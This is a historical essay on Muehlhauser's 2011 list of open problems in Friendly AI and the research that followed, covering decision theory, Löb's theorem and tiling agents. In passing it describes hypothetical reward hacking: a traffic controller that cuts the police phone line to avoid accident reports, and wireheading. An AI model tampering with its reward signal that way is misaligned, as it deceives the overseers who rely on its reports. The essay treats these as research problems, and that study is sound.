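# Luke Muehlhauser's "So You Want to Save the World" and the Early Lists of Open Problems in Friendly AI

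## Why newcomers to Friendly AI asked for a list of problems

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, published *So You Want to Save the World* around the turn of 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The post lists open research questions that he thought people needed to answer before anyone built a machine far more intelligent than humans. He wrote that most readers could help best by donating money, and meant the list for the few who could do the research themselves.

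Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit, in July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its first official mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 2010 its stated mission had shifted toward developing the theory of such a system and building a community of researchers. The "Singularity" in the name refers to the arrival of machine intelligence above human level. In January 2013 the organization became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

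"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for a very capable AI designed so that its goals are good for humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined it by outward behavior, saying that an AI that can make plans in the real world should benefit humans and not harm them. He wanted this to hold for machines far beyond human ability, so he ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed. An unfriendly AI could harm people without hating them. In an example Yudkowsky expected from skeptics, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it kills everyone by turning the whole solar system into computing hardware.

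Yudkowsky also imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side actually causes fewer crashes. The same example can explain three terms that recur in the early problem lists.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. The traffic controller's could be minus the number of accidents in a year, so a year with 3 accidents scores −3 and beats a year with 12. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions given its beliefs and goals. The textbook rule is to take the action with the highest average score, where each possible score is weighted by its probability. Under this rule, a signal plan certain to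 cause 5 accidents (−5) beats a plan with even odds of 0 or 12 (−6).

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Under CEV, a Sinister who insists on the left but would change his mind after studying the accident figures counts as wanting the safer side. Yudkowsky set out the proposal in a 38-page paper in 2004. A later LessWrong post, *Is it time to start thinking about what AI Friendliness means?*, describes the paper as an attempt to formalize somewhat how a Friendly AI should behave. More than seven years after the paper, Muehlhauser still knew of no procedure for extrapolating values that might plausibly work.

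Muehlhauser joined the Institute as an intern in April 2011, became its executive director that November and held the post until 2015. According to Timelines, he turned the organization around, making it more professional and shifting its effort toward research. He later became a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, where he worked on AI governance. One of his first proposals as an intern was that the Institute write a technical document on the open problems in Friendly AI. Other people had already been asking for something similar.

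### Problems and tasks

By 2010 the Institute had several ways of interesting people in Friendly AI. It had run an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, since 2006. Yudkowsky had started LessWrong in February 2009, and many participants in the Institute's Visiting Fellows program, which began the same year, first heard of the organization there. The Institute had much less to offer people once they were interested. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, Muehlhauser wrote that the first question from someone newly persuaded is often "Okay, so what's the technical research agenda?" The Institute's published research program did include the "Mathematical Formalization of the 'Friendly AI' Concept", but the Institute warned in its description of this area that finding such a formalization was itself a difficult research question. The description gave a mathematician little idea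 of what to try first.

Alicorn's (2009) LessWrong post *The First Step is to Admit That You Have a Problem* had already separated tasks from problems. A task is something a person can simply do to reach a state of affairs they prefer. A problem is a bad state of affairs that the person may have no idea how to get out of. Someone who wants a peanut butter sandwich has a task if they have bread, peanut butter and the know-how, but a problem if they have no bread. Solving a problem means turning it into tasks, or "taskifying" it, and then carrying them out. A lack of resources, facts or skill may stand in the way.

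One of the site's editors commented under the post that people who skip the conversion panic a little when they face something they do not know how to solve, and at once propose a "solution" that looks like a task but will not work. The editor had just seen this at the Summit, where two lunch companions, newcomers without a list, spent an hour and a half compulsively "solving" the whole of Friendly AI.

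On 14 December 2010, a LessWrong user called multifoliaterose applied Alicorn's distinction to the Institute in a post titled "Friendly AI Research and Taskification". Multifoliaterose complained that nobody had divided the problem of building a Friendly AI finely enough to allow systematic progress, but did not claim that doing so would guarantee success. Some problems are mathematically undecidable, physical law rules out solutions to others, and others may have solutions that humans will never find. But multifoliaterose argued that the problem could not be solved without being divided into tasks, and so doubted that funding Friendly AI research was a cost-effective way to reduce the risk of human extinction.

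People who are optimistic about hard problems often cite the moon landing or the discovery of what stars are made of. Multifoliaterose answered that we notice and remember the successes. Richard Guy's *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory* is full of problems on which mathematicians are stuck. Multifoliaterose singled out the question, inspired by the ancient Greeks, of whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers (numbers that equal the sum of their smaller divisors, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3). Researchers owe their record as much to choosing problems well as to ambition.

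Multifoliaterose could at least picture a route to building an AI, but saw nothing comparable for making it Friendly. The route to an AI started from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes, favors the simpler ones and acts on the result. No computer can run AIXI, but programmers had built an approximation that uses random sampling, and clever tricks might make better approximations practical. For Friendliness, it was unclear how one would even begin to make a hypothetical AI recognize human beings as special. That seemed to depend on how the AI worked inside, which nobody knew, and one would still have to make the AI benevolent toward the people it recognized. Multifoliaterose thought Yudkowsky's idea was about as fleshed out, relative to the size of the job, as the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea of enclosing a star to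 capture its energy, and considered it a better bet to work toward emulating the brain of a trusted and highly intelligent person in software. The post ended by asking whether anyone had even a conjectural breakdown of the problem into tasks.

### The replies

One commenter replied with the example of the atomic bomb. In 1939, the commenter wrote, nobody knew whether it was possible to split an atom, let alone how to make a weapon of it, and six years later atomic weapons had killed an enormous number of civilians. The example suggests that a problem that looks intractable may not stay so. But the commenter's date is off by a few months, which matters because physicists already had a research program for most of 1939. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks. Physicists could then measure how many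 neutrons each fission released and ask which isotope was responsible.

The year 1933 suits the argument better. Multifoliaterose read about the period and found that Ernest Rutherford had that year called hopes of practical atomic power "moonshine", and that Einstein and Bohr had expressed similar doubts. The author conceded that such expert pessimism now deserved less weight, but kept the main point that without a compelling research agenda, the chance of success still looked vanishingly small. That seems right as far as it goes. Nuclear physics shows that a field can go from no visible path to a clear one in a few years, but not that anyone can bring this about on purpose, since the path opened with an experimental result that its discoverers had not expected. Another commenter repeated the author's warning about remembered successes by pointing out that people in 1939 also did not know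 how to teleport.

The commenter who brought up the bomb also argued that Friendly AI was neglected. The commenter guessed that the whole world spent one or two million dollars a year on it, while a single supercomputer used partly for brain simulation had cost about a hundred million. With so little being spent, even a small chance of useful work might justify spending more. Someone else objected that there must still be some reason to believe the chance exists, because neglect alone would make praying to Zeus an even better investment.

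Other commenters tried to supply the breakdown. One proposed starting with decision theory, by working out what information specifies a decision problem, then learning to extract that information from a human, and only then writing an efficient program to make the decisions. Another wanted to use neuroscience to find out what humans value and how they reason about values, automate that reasoning, and give the result to an AI as its goal. This commenter thought the plan was "full of highly concrete tasks". Multifoliaterose encouraged the second commenter to write the tasks down, and told the first that only the opening stage looked workable, and that although research in decision theory might lead to Friendly AI one day, so might solid-state physics, by some roundabout route. The proposals support the original complaint more than they answer it, because both commenters thought they could see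 the way forward, but they described different ones and neither had divided theirs into tasks that someone else could take up.

A participant in the Visiting Fellows program, who stressed that he was speaking mostly for himself, replied that he and others were working on a "Friendliness roadmap" and already had lists of hundreds of problems. They preferred to work quietly for now, partly because outsiders might mistake their work for the Institute's and partly because they didn't yet know what security precautions made sense. One reader was furious that they were keeping hundreds of subproblems that needed solving secret from the people who might solve them. The fellow answered that nobody knew which of the subproblems needed to be solved, or whether they were phrased properly. He called the lists "quarter-done brainstorming sessions" and thought the group might start listing open problems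 for outsiders in a few months.

His correction explains much of why a public list took so long. Writing down hundreds of questions about Friendly AI was apparently easy, but choosing among them was hard because nobody can say that a question needs an answer without some account of how the answer would help. The fellows were still trying to combine their lists into such an account, despite disagreements about emphasis. The Institute's culture may also have contributed to the delay. An earlier visiting fellow recalled in the same thread that when he had urged people to do this kind of work, they usually replied that they should leave all thinking about Friendliness to Yudkowsky.

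Not everyone outside the Institute wanted the problems published, either. In a post called *Open Problems*, Muehlhauser announced that he meant to define the problems of Friendly AI in public. A commenter asked whether the Institute had changed its mind about secrecy, since the Manhattan Project would surely never have published a list of the questions one must answer to build a nuclear bomb. Muehlhauser replied that he hoped to publish only definitions that would reduce the danger, and that he knew of no change of strategy.

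### A job for Terence Tao

In February 2011 the Institute told GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that it was still trying to "lay the basic groundwork" for a project to build a Friendly AI, according to GiveWell's notes of the conversation (GiveWell, 2011). It said the project might cost several million dollars a year, given the right groundwork and the right team. That May, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell asked Jaan Tallinn whether the Institute had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, was a supporter of the Institute and had recently matched other people's donations to it. In the transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he says that he knows little of its research output, and that by far its most important contribution was to point out the problem. His answer fits the taskification thread, in which people accepted that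 there was a problem but could not find the tasks.

In November 2011, with Muehlhauser newly in charge, LessWrong readers submitted questions for him to answer on video. One that they voted up to a score of 90 came from a user called XiXiDu. Suppose someone as capable as Terence Tao offered to work on Friendly AI full-time and for free: what would the Institute tell them to do? Tao is a mathematician at UCLA and a winner of the Fields Medal. XiXiDu added a narrower version, asking whether there were any known subproblems that called for expertise the Institute lacked. The question is a good test because it removes the usual excuses. Money is no obstacle and neither is talent, so if the Institute still has nothing definite to hand over, the fault must lie in its understanding of the problem or in its willingness to share it. (Readers later disagreed about whether Muehlhauser's answers were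 too vague.)

A question about rigor received nearly as many votes. The questioner said that essentially no academics believed the Institute was doing high-quality research, and that this would make it hard to recruit professors. Muehlhauser replied that he talked almost non-stop inside the Institute about the need to publish its research, and he listed a document on open problems among the papers in progress.

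In *Open Problems*, Muehlhauser had already observed that even people able to work on Friendly AI often didn't know clearly what the problems were or how they affected one another. He thought a good list would define each problem with some precision, explain how it bears on the others, point to existing research and suggest where to go next. His models were lists from physics and mathematics. Henri Poincaré had named three unsolved problems in physics, and the young Einstein, who had read Poincaré's book, dealt with all three in 1905. David Hilbert's 23 problems had occupied mathematicians for a century.

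Poincaré had an advantage over anyone listing problems in Friendly AI, because he could point to experiments. They had shown that light knocks electrons out of metal and that pollen grains jitter in water, and they had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether. A physicist who doubted that these were real puzzles could look at the measurements. In 2011 there was no Friendly AI to measure, so a list of problems also had to include the reasons for taking each one seriously. One reader asked Muehlhauser to lay out the chain of inferences behind each problem so that a newcomer could see why it mattered. Another asked which approach to Friendly AI the list would assume, since a plan that relies on emulated human brains leaves different questions open from a plan to program an AI from scratch. Muehlhauser promised to mark which problems mattered in which scenario. A volunteer like XiXiDu's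 imaginary Tao would therefore need a question stated clearly enough to work on, an argument that answering it would help make AI friendly, and a first paper to read or a first special case to try.

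## What the post listed and how it stated the problems

Muehlhauser published his list, *So You Want to Save the World*, in December 2011. It was up by the 28th, when someone submitted it to Hacker News, and MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) includes it among the articles he wrote that month. He kept editing it afterwards. The copy now on LessWrong opens with a notice that the post is "very out-of-date" and a link to MIRI's research page. The notice is undated but was probably added after January 2013, when the Institute took the name MIRI.

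### Advice and warnings

Muehlhauser opened by writing that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers would have to save the world. He suggested that donors give to the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, and he thought a "philanthropic banker" could do more good than a charity worker or a researcher. The Singularity Institute had a stake in this advice, since it had launched its winter fundraiser that month. According to MIRI, it had raised a little over $40,000 by mid-January and still had $60,000 to go.

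Muehlhauser advised readers who still wanted to do research to spend a few hours on five works first: Yudkowsky on AI as a global risk, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on emulating a whole brain, the philosopher David Chalmers on the Singularity, Steve Omohundro on "rationally shaped" AI, and Stuart Armstrong and colleagues on AI that only answers questions. For a quicker version, he quoted a summary by Daniel Dewey, a research associate of the Institute. Dewey argued that an "intelligence explosion" is very likely because hardware and software keep improving and most AIs would have economic reasons to become more intelligent. He also argued that what people count as good is complicated, so these AIs would not share human values unless someone made a great effort to build them in.

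Dewey's case for hope relied partly on a thought experiment called Gandhi's pill. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people killed. An AI with good goals would have the same reason to keep them while it rewrote itself. Dewey also appealed to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules of consistency acts as if maximizing a utility function. He took this to suggest that some formally stated goal captures what we most prefer. One commenter could not see how that followed, since the theorem applies only once you have specified the decision problem. An entry in Muehlhauser's list gives another reason for doubt, since it cites evidence that people break those consistency rules.

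One of the three warnings he put before the list was that defining each problem is part of the problem. He quoted the mathematician Richard Bellman, who wrote in 1961 that putting a verbal problem into precise mathematical form is "itself a problem of major difficulty". For encouragement he named people who had managed it, including Claude Shannon, who made the vague idea of information measurable. In Shannon's theory a message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit and the winner of a race among eight equally matched horses carries three. The example shows what Muehlhauser was hoping for, but it is weak evidence that Friendliness can be made precise in the same way. Multifoliaterose's point about remembered successes applies here too, since people don't compile lists of the concepts that stayed vague.

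The post also warned that nobody knew the shape of the whole problem. Friendly AI and CEV might not be coherent ideas, given how confused human values are, and it might be better to aim for an "Oracle AI", a confined system that answers questions. Some problems might resist precise statement because people lacked an insight, and others because they were "irreparably confused". A researcher would badly want to know which kind a problem was, but the two are hard to tell apart.

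Muehlhauser also warned that the priorities were unclear. He didn't know whether researchers should work on controlling AI or on strategy, whether AI was more urgent than synthetic biology, or even whether it was time to do research at all. He suggested that it might be better to spend seven of the next ten years raising money and improving people's reasoning, and only then hire more and better researchers.

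### The questions

*So You Want to Save the World* now contains 29 questions in three groups: 10 on safe AI architectures, 7 on safe AI goals and 12 on strategy. It may once have contained 30, since a new entry, "How can we be sure a Friendly AI development team will be altruistic?", was announced in a comment under the post but is not in the current text. Muehlhauser called it a "first step" document and thought he had probably stated every problem poorly.

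The questions on architectures concern how to build an AI that can be confined or can hold a safe set of goals. One is how to give an AI a utility function over the external world. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement, meaning they try to maximize a reward signal. Suppose engineers reward the traffic controller on Yudkowsky's imaginary planet whenever a day passes without an accident report. The controller can earn its reward by preventing accidents or by cutting the telephone line to the police. Muehlhauser pointed to Dewey's idea of a "value learner", which assigns probabilities to several candidate utility functions, revises them as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best average score across the candidates. He called this only a first step. A full answer would have to specify what counts as evidence for a candidate, in a way that the machine has no reason to tamper with.

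Another problem on the list is how an agent can keep its goals when its model of the world changes. Suppose an AI had been built in the 1780s to keep houses full of caloric, the fluid that many chemists then thought heat was. Once it learned that heat is the motion of molecules, its utility function would no longer refer to anything. A person would go on keeping the houses warm, but the AI would need a rule for translating the old goal into the new physics. In a 2011 paper that Muehlhauser cited, Peter de Blanc described this as a crisis for the agent and suggested some partial solutions. One reader commented that the problem matters for Friendly AI because a machine that protects humans under one definition could make a discovery in physics, redefine them, and find that they no longer appear in its utility function.

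Three of the ten problems are to find something "ideal": an ideal prior (the probabilities an agent starts with before it sees any evidence), an ideal theory of logical uncertainty, and an ideal computable approximation of perfect Bayesianism, which is reasoning that always updates probabilities correctly. Most of the difficulty is in defining "ideal", as the third one shows. Muehlhauser cited proofs that both exact and approximate Bayesian calculation in unrestricted networks of variables are NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. He then named three families of shortcuts that people use. To call one shortcut ideal, you would have to say which cases the AI will meet, how much computing time it has and which errors matter most. The entry specifies none of these, so two researchers could both claim to have solved the problem with different algorithms.

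The questions on goals ask what an AI should want. One is how to construct a utility function from what humans want, given that human wants seem not to fit one. Muehlhauser cited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose 1979 paper contains a good example. Offered either 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, most of their subjects took the certain money. Offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, most went for the 4,000. Give winning nothing a score of 0, and write u for the score of each prize. The first preference requires

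u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

The second requires 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000), and multiplying both sides by 4 gives

u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000).

No utility function is consistent with both choices. A machine that observes someone making them cannot determine from the choices alone which one to treat as the mistake. Muehlhauser noted that existing methods for extracting preferences covered only narrow ranges, such as the preferences needed for one piece of decision-support software. He proposed instead letting actual people think about their preferences for a very long time, perhaps as emulations running in software, which could think faster and inspect themselves more easily. He worried that work on emulations would produce dangerous brain-inspired AI before it produced the emulations.

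He also asked how to deal with normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what is right, in case someone builds the AI before anyone settles the questions of morality. One could weight each moral theory by its probability and average their verdicts, but the result would depend on how each theory's scores are scaled. Suppose the traffic controller gives 70% probability to a theory that counts only total deaths and 30% to one that forbids endangering one person to save others. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by 100 doesn't change what that theory recommends, but it lets the theory dominate the average. A solution therefore needs either a way to compare scores between theories or a method that doesn't require comparing them. Muehlhauser credited Andrew Sepielli and Bostrom with the initial steps. In the last entry in the group, he asked whether an AI could instead work out what is "morally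 right" for itself, though he added that it might only conclude that our moral concepts are incoherent.

Strategy is the largest group, even though the post opens by calling for technical work. Its entries cover forecasting, arms races, fundraising, governments and the safety of publishing, and many of them suit an economist or a policy researcher better than a mathematician. One example is Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The choice is easy for vaccines but harder for brain emulation. Emulated researchers might solve Friendly AI, but the work of creating them might give someone else the means to build an unfriendly one. Unlike a mathematical proof, an answer would be a judgment about which result is likely to come first, and new evidence could overturn it.

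Muehlhauser's second-to-last entry is a strategy question that affects all the others: which problems must humans solve, and which can they leave to an AI? If an AI could safely do the moral philosophy, people could put off most of the questions about goals. But they would first need an AI they could trust to do it, which raises the questions about architectures again.

### From bullets to paragraphs

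Muehlhauser had earlier shared a draft of the list with LessWrong, drawing on notes by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Institute. The draft had 30 bullets, mostly a sentence or two long, with 11 on architectures, 8 on goals and 11 on strategy. The finished post has about as many questions, but most of them come with a short paragraph of explanation and at least one reference.

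Most of the regrouping was sensible. The draft had a separate bullet on anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that you exist to observe anything. In the post, this became a step toward the ideal prior. Muehlhauser split a bullet on constructing and extrapolating human values into two entries. He merged another, about which kinds of minds deserve moral weight, into the question of what counts as a human. He took the question of whether CEV and Friendly AI are coherent off the list but kept it among the warnings. The question of what to leave to an AI, which had appeared only in the draft's preliminaries, became its own entry.

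Readers of the draft seem to have helped with the references. One had looked for literature on logical uncertainty and recommended work by Jon Williamson and Rolf Haenni, and both names appear in the finished entry.

The post omits some useful detail from the draft. In the draft, the problem was how to give an architecture "like AIXI" a utility function over the external world, and whether this would stop a superintelligence from "wireheading" (seizing control of its own reward signal) or shutting itself off. The post extends the problem to any "transparent AI architecture" and drops the second question. A mathematician reading the draft knew which equations to modify and had a test for the result. The post explains better why the problem matters, but its version is harder to start working on.

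### The 5-and-10 problem

One of the listed problems on architectures is to develop a timeless decision theory "with the bugs worked out". In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky had proposed that an agent treat itself as a computation whose result other computations may share. His main test was Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Causal decision theory, which considers only what your act can cause, recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed. Yudkowsky's theory recommends taking only the closed box, because the prediction depends on the same computation as your choice.

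As an example of a bug Muehlhauser named the "5-and-10 problem", but he did not explain it. He linked to an account by Gary Drescher, adding that Drescher did not use the example of $5 and $10. One reader responded with "What?" Muehlhauser then offered an explanation by Armstrong, admitted that some people thought Drescher's more accurate, and wished that somebody would write a short paper he could cite. Another commenter told him that he had just described a different problem, and gave what the commenter considered the right one. An agent that wants money must choose between $5 and $10, and reasons as follows:

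1. Suppose I choose $5.
2. I always choose whatever gives me more money.
3. So $5 must be more money than $10.
4. Therefore I should choose $5.

The agent is supposed to choose by comparing the two amounts. In this argument, it instead assumes a choice, combines that assumption with what it knows about itself, and deduces that the choice was right.

The explanation the commenter rejected was probably what is now called the "heavy ghost" problem. In it, the agent looks for true statements of the form "if I do X, I get y" and does the X with the highest y. It knows that $10 is better than $5, so it concludes that it will never choose $5. In ordinary logic, an if-then statement with a false first half is true whatever the second half is. "If I choose $5, I get a billion dollars" is therefore true, and the agent takes the $5. LessWrong's wiki page *5-and-10* now presents both arguments as versions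 of one problem, which is reasonable because in both the agent goes wrong when it considers an action it may not take.

In *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*, the same error appears in an agent simple enough to program. The agent searches for a proof of the statement S, "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". If it finds a proof it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. A standard argument shows that, given enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5. Suppose S is provable. The agent then takes the $5, which makes the first half of S true, and the second half is also true because the agent does not take the $10. So the agent can prove that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself, so the agent can prove S.

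Everything the agent has proved is true, but "if I take $10, I get $0" is true only because the agent never takes the $10. A sensible agent would want to know what would happen if it did. A solution would be a definition of "what would happen if this program chose X" that gives the right answer even when the program can prove that it will not choose X. One commenter thought that an agent following timeless decision theory would avoid the error, because imagining a different choice cuts the link between the choice and the agent's desire for money. The reply was that the problem is precisely how to get to the comparison of $5 and $10 correctly. Someone else remarked that any agent so easily fooled would be less intelligent than a human. Another commenter answered that this may be so, but knowing it does not help you build an agent that is immune to the error.

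A few comments turned a passing mention into a problem that a logician could start on immediately, with a small example and an obviously wrong answer to eliminate. The entry on extrapolating human values has no comparable test, so two people could propose different procedures and have no agreed case on which to compare them.

### What a volunteer would still have to work out

Muehlhauser did not rank the 29 questions, one of which is "Which interventions should we prioritize?" He also did not estimate how hard each one was or say what a person should know before trying it. The post presents the problems as if they were similar in size, although replacing Bayesian calculation with something faster was already a large field with textbooks, while value extrapolation had, by his own account, mostly produced proofs that certain approaches fail. A few entries suggest an order of work. For the ideal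 prior, he proposed dealing with anthropics, then improving on Solomonoff induction (the method behind AIXI's preference for simple explanations), and then finding an approximation that a computer can run. For most of the others, the first step was to read the references and look for a gap.

One commenter asked whether anyone had emailed the list to experts such as Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. The reply, apparently from Muehlhauser, was that he planned to write more precise specifications before systematically sending the problems to top academics. He later conceded in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* that the post mapped only "broad categories of research questions" and did not explain the technical research agenda.

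## Turning a listed question into mathematics

Around June 2012, Muehlhauser explained in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* how the Institute could write the technical agenda that his post had left out. Under this plan, Yudkowsky would spend a month describing the problems in a series of LessWrong posts. Muehlhauser would then organize about ten researchers to restate them in academic form over several months, and the Institute would publish the result, possibly in a journal. He estimated that the project would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other contributors.

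His sample problems were narrower than most entries in the post. One was to find a "non-Cartesian" version of Solomonoff induction, meaning one that works for a reasoner that is part of the world it observes. The standard version predicts observations as if the reasoner were outside that world. Muehlhauser expected to email the finished document to people who asked for the agenda, so he didn't much mind where it appeared.

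The problems came out one at a time instead. In early 2013 the newly renamed MIRI shifted from public outreach to technical research, and Yudkowsky began a series called "Open Problems in Friendly AI". The first paper was about the economics of an intelligence explosion, which Muehlhauser considered strategy rather than Friendly AI theory. The second was about agents that rewrite themselves. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it took about two months of researchers' time, as much as Muehlhauser had allotted for Yudkowsky's share of the entire document. MIRI then tried a less time-consuming method, in which Yudkowsky gave a Facebook group a rough explanation of a problem and other people turned it into LessWrong posts.

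MIRI also held five research workshops in 2013. The first had 12 participants and lasted three weeks, though only five stayed throughout. The participants tried as many problems as they could, to find out which ones they could make progress on. The later workshops each lasted a week and concentrated on one or two topics. The last one led to seven technical reports.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) set out the agenda in three parts. "Highly reliable agent designs" covers how to build an agent that really pursues the goals it has, "error-tolerant agent designs" covers agents that let their programmers correct them, and "value specification" covers how to give an agent goals worth pursuing. The agenda is limited to problems that people could start on at once, that few others were studying, that bear on safety in particular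 and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. It leaves out program verification, which Soares and Fallenstein considered crucial, because others were already studying it. It also leaves out strategy, the largest group in Muehlhauser's post.

### An agent that rewrites itself

One question carried from the post into the agenda is how an agent can approve changes to its own decision procedure. Suppose the traffic controller on Yudkowsky's imaginary planet uses a signal plan only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the plan is safe. It is considering handing its job to a faster successor that follows the same rule. The controller can't check every plan the successor will choose, because if it could predict them all, the successor would be no smarter than the controller. Yudkowsky and his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor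 Vinge.

The controller does know that the successor will use a plan only if T proves the plan safe. Write φ for "this plan is safe" and □φ for "T proves φ". To approve the successor, the controller has to get from the second statement to the first, so it needs to prove

□φ → φ.

A person who trusts T would take this step without thinking. But Löb's theorem, which also causes the trouble in the 5-and-10 problem, states that

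if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ,

where "T ⊢" means "T proves". In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ itself. The controller can therefore take the step for plans that T can prove safe directly, but it has no general argument that covers whatever the successor may come up with. If T could take the step for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The successor may be perfectly safe, and the controller still cannot prove it. This is the Löbian obstacle.

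One workaround is to give the controller a stronger system than its successor has. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A controller that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂. If it rewrites itself once a day starting on Monday, it uses T₀ by Wednesday, and on Thursday it can't approve another successor of the same kind. Starting with T₁₀₀ would only postpone this by 97 days.

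*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) was the second paper in the series. Agents "tile" if they approve successors much like themselves, goals included, so the pattern repeats like floor tiles. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical methods can avoid the obstacle. One, the "infinite waterfall", replaces the countdown with an endless sequence of systems, each of which can justify trusting the next. Benya Fallenstein, a mathematician who later co-wrote the agenda, had made progress on another method at the first 2013 workshop.

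The methods apply to agents that reason by proof, and the paper has only what its abstract calls a "very crude" extension to probabilities. New evidence can lower a probability but can't invalidate a proof. A successor with more evidence may therefore be right to reject a plan that its parent thought best, and the parent needs a reason to trust the successor anyway. The paper also leaves open how to state the rule for an agent with limited computing time. Such an agent cannot find the best possible action, and a rule that accepts any action above some threshold is too weak.

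Too much trust causes a different failure. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* describes a "procrastination paradox", in which an agent puts off an important task forever. Suppose the agent has to press a button once, on any day. It proves that its successor will press the button, so it does nothing today. The successor reasons the same way tomorrow, as does each one after it, and the button never gets pressed.

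### The dispute over the Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky did not think real AIs would look like the agents in the paper. He compared the work to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Such a description is a long way from a good chess computer, but someone who can't give one is confused about chess. He wanted something like proof because small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting an agent's goals, the agent has about a 37% chance of keeping its goals intact through a million rewrites.

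One commenter under the post objected that a self-improving AI could be modeled in countless ways. The AI could resemble the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts its own weights, so work on any one model seemed very unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper on how an economy could build another economy with the same underlying prices. He thought any exact model was useful at this stage because people could then state exactly what it failed to do.

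That autumn, Muehlhauser argued on LessWrong that theoretical discovery is often slower than it needs to be, and that this explained why MIRI had found so many easy results. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, disagreed. In his experience, somebody had already explored almost every promising idea he came up with. He suspected that MIRI's results came easily because nobody else worked on its problems, and compared some of them to his high-school hobby of inventing mathematical objects and studying their properties.

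Steinhardt also doubted that the Löbian obstacle would matter in practice. Humans predict their own behavior reasonably well without running into it. Programmers routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method can do so for every program. An AI could choose successors that were easy to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and verify what happens in each.

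Fallenstein answered that the obstacle is an AI's inability to trust its successors' reasoning, not the difficulty of checking programs in general. Suppose the first AI builds a second, which builds a third, and so on up to the millionth. Neither the programmers nor the first AI can examine the millionth's design, so they have to argue that it is safe because each AI in the chain builds only safe successors. That argument requires the first AI to trust the reasoning of the others, and Löb's theorem blocks that. Fallenstein pointed out that Steinhardt relied on the same kind of trust when he assumed that a change with a proof of safety would in fact be safe.

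The disagreement had narrowed by the end of the exchange. Steinhardt agreed, with some hedging, that he expected some form of reasoning closer to human thought to avoid Löb's theorem and still be safe enough. Fallenstein thought this possible but unlikely. Fallenstein could produce toy models that ran into the obstacle, but not a realistic AI that did, because nobody could yet write down a realistic AI of the relevant kind. This answers Steinhardt's point about checking programs but does not resolve his main doubt.

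Paul Christiano, a researcher who had done the central work at MIRI's November 2012 workshop, agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of his result. But he pointed out that nobody had a formal account of the thought "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He thought the lack of a theory was interesting rather than unimportant, because people manage to have that thought.

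On 27 October 2013, Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and GiveWell's Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. Amodei was then a biophysics postdoc and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The transcript (MIRI, 2014) opens with Karnofsky explaining that he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad without really knowing what it was. Amodei asked whether an AI would be unsafe if it included a vision system that had learned from data and that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was happy to include one, provided it only supplied information and did not decide how the AI changed itself. Steinhardt thought it might be possible to add safety later in development, though this would take more technical work.

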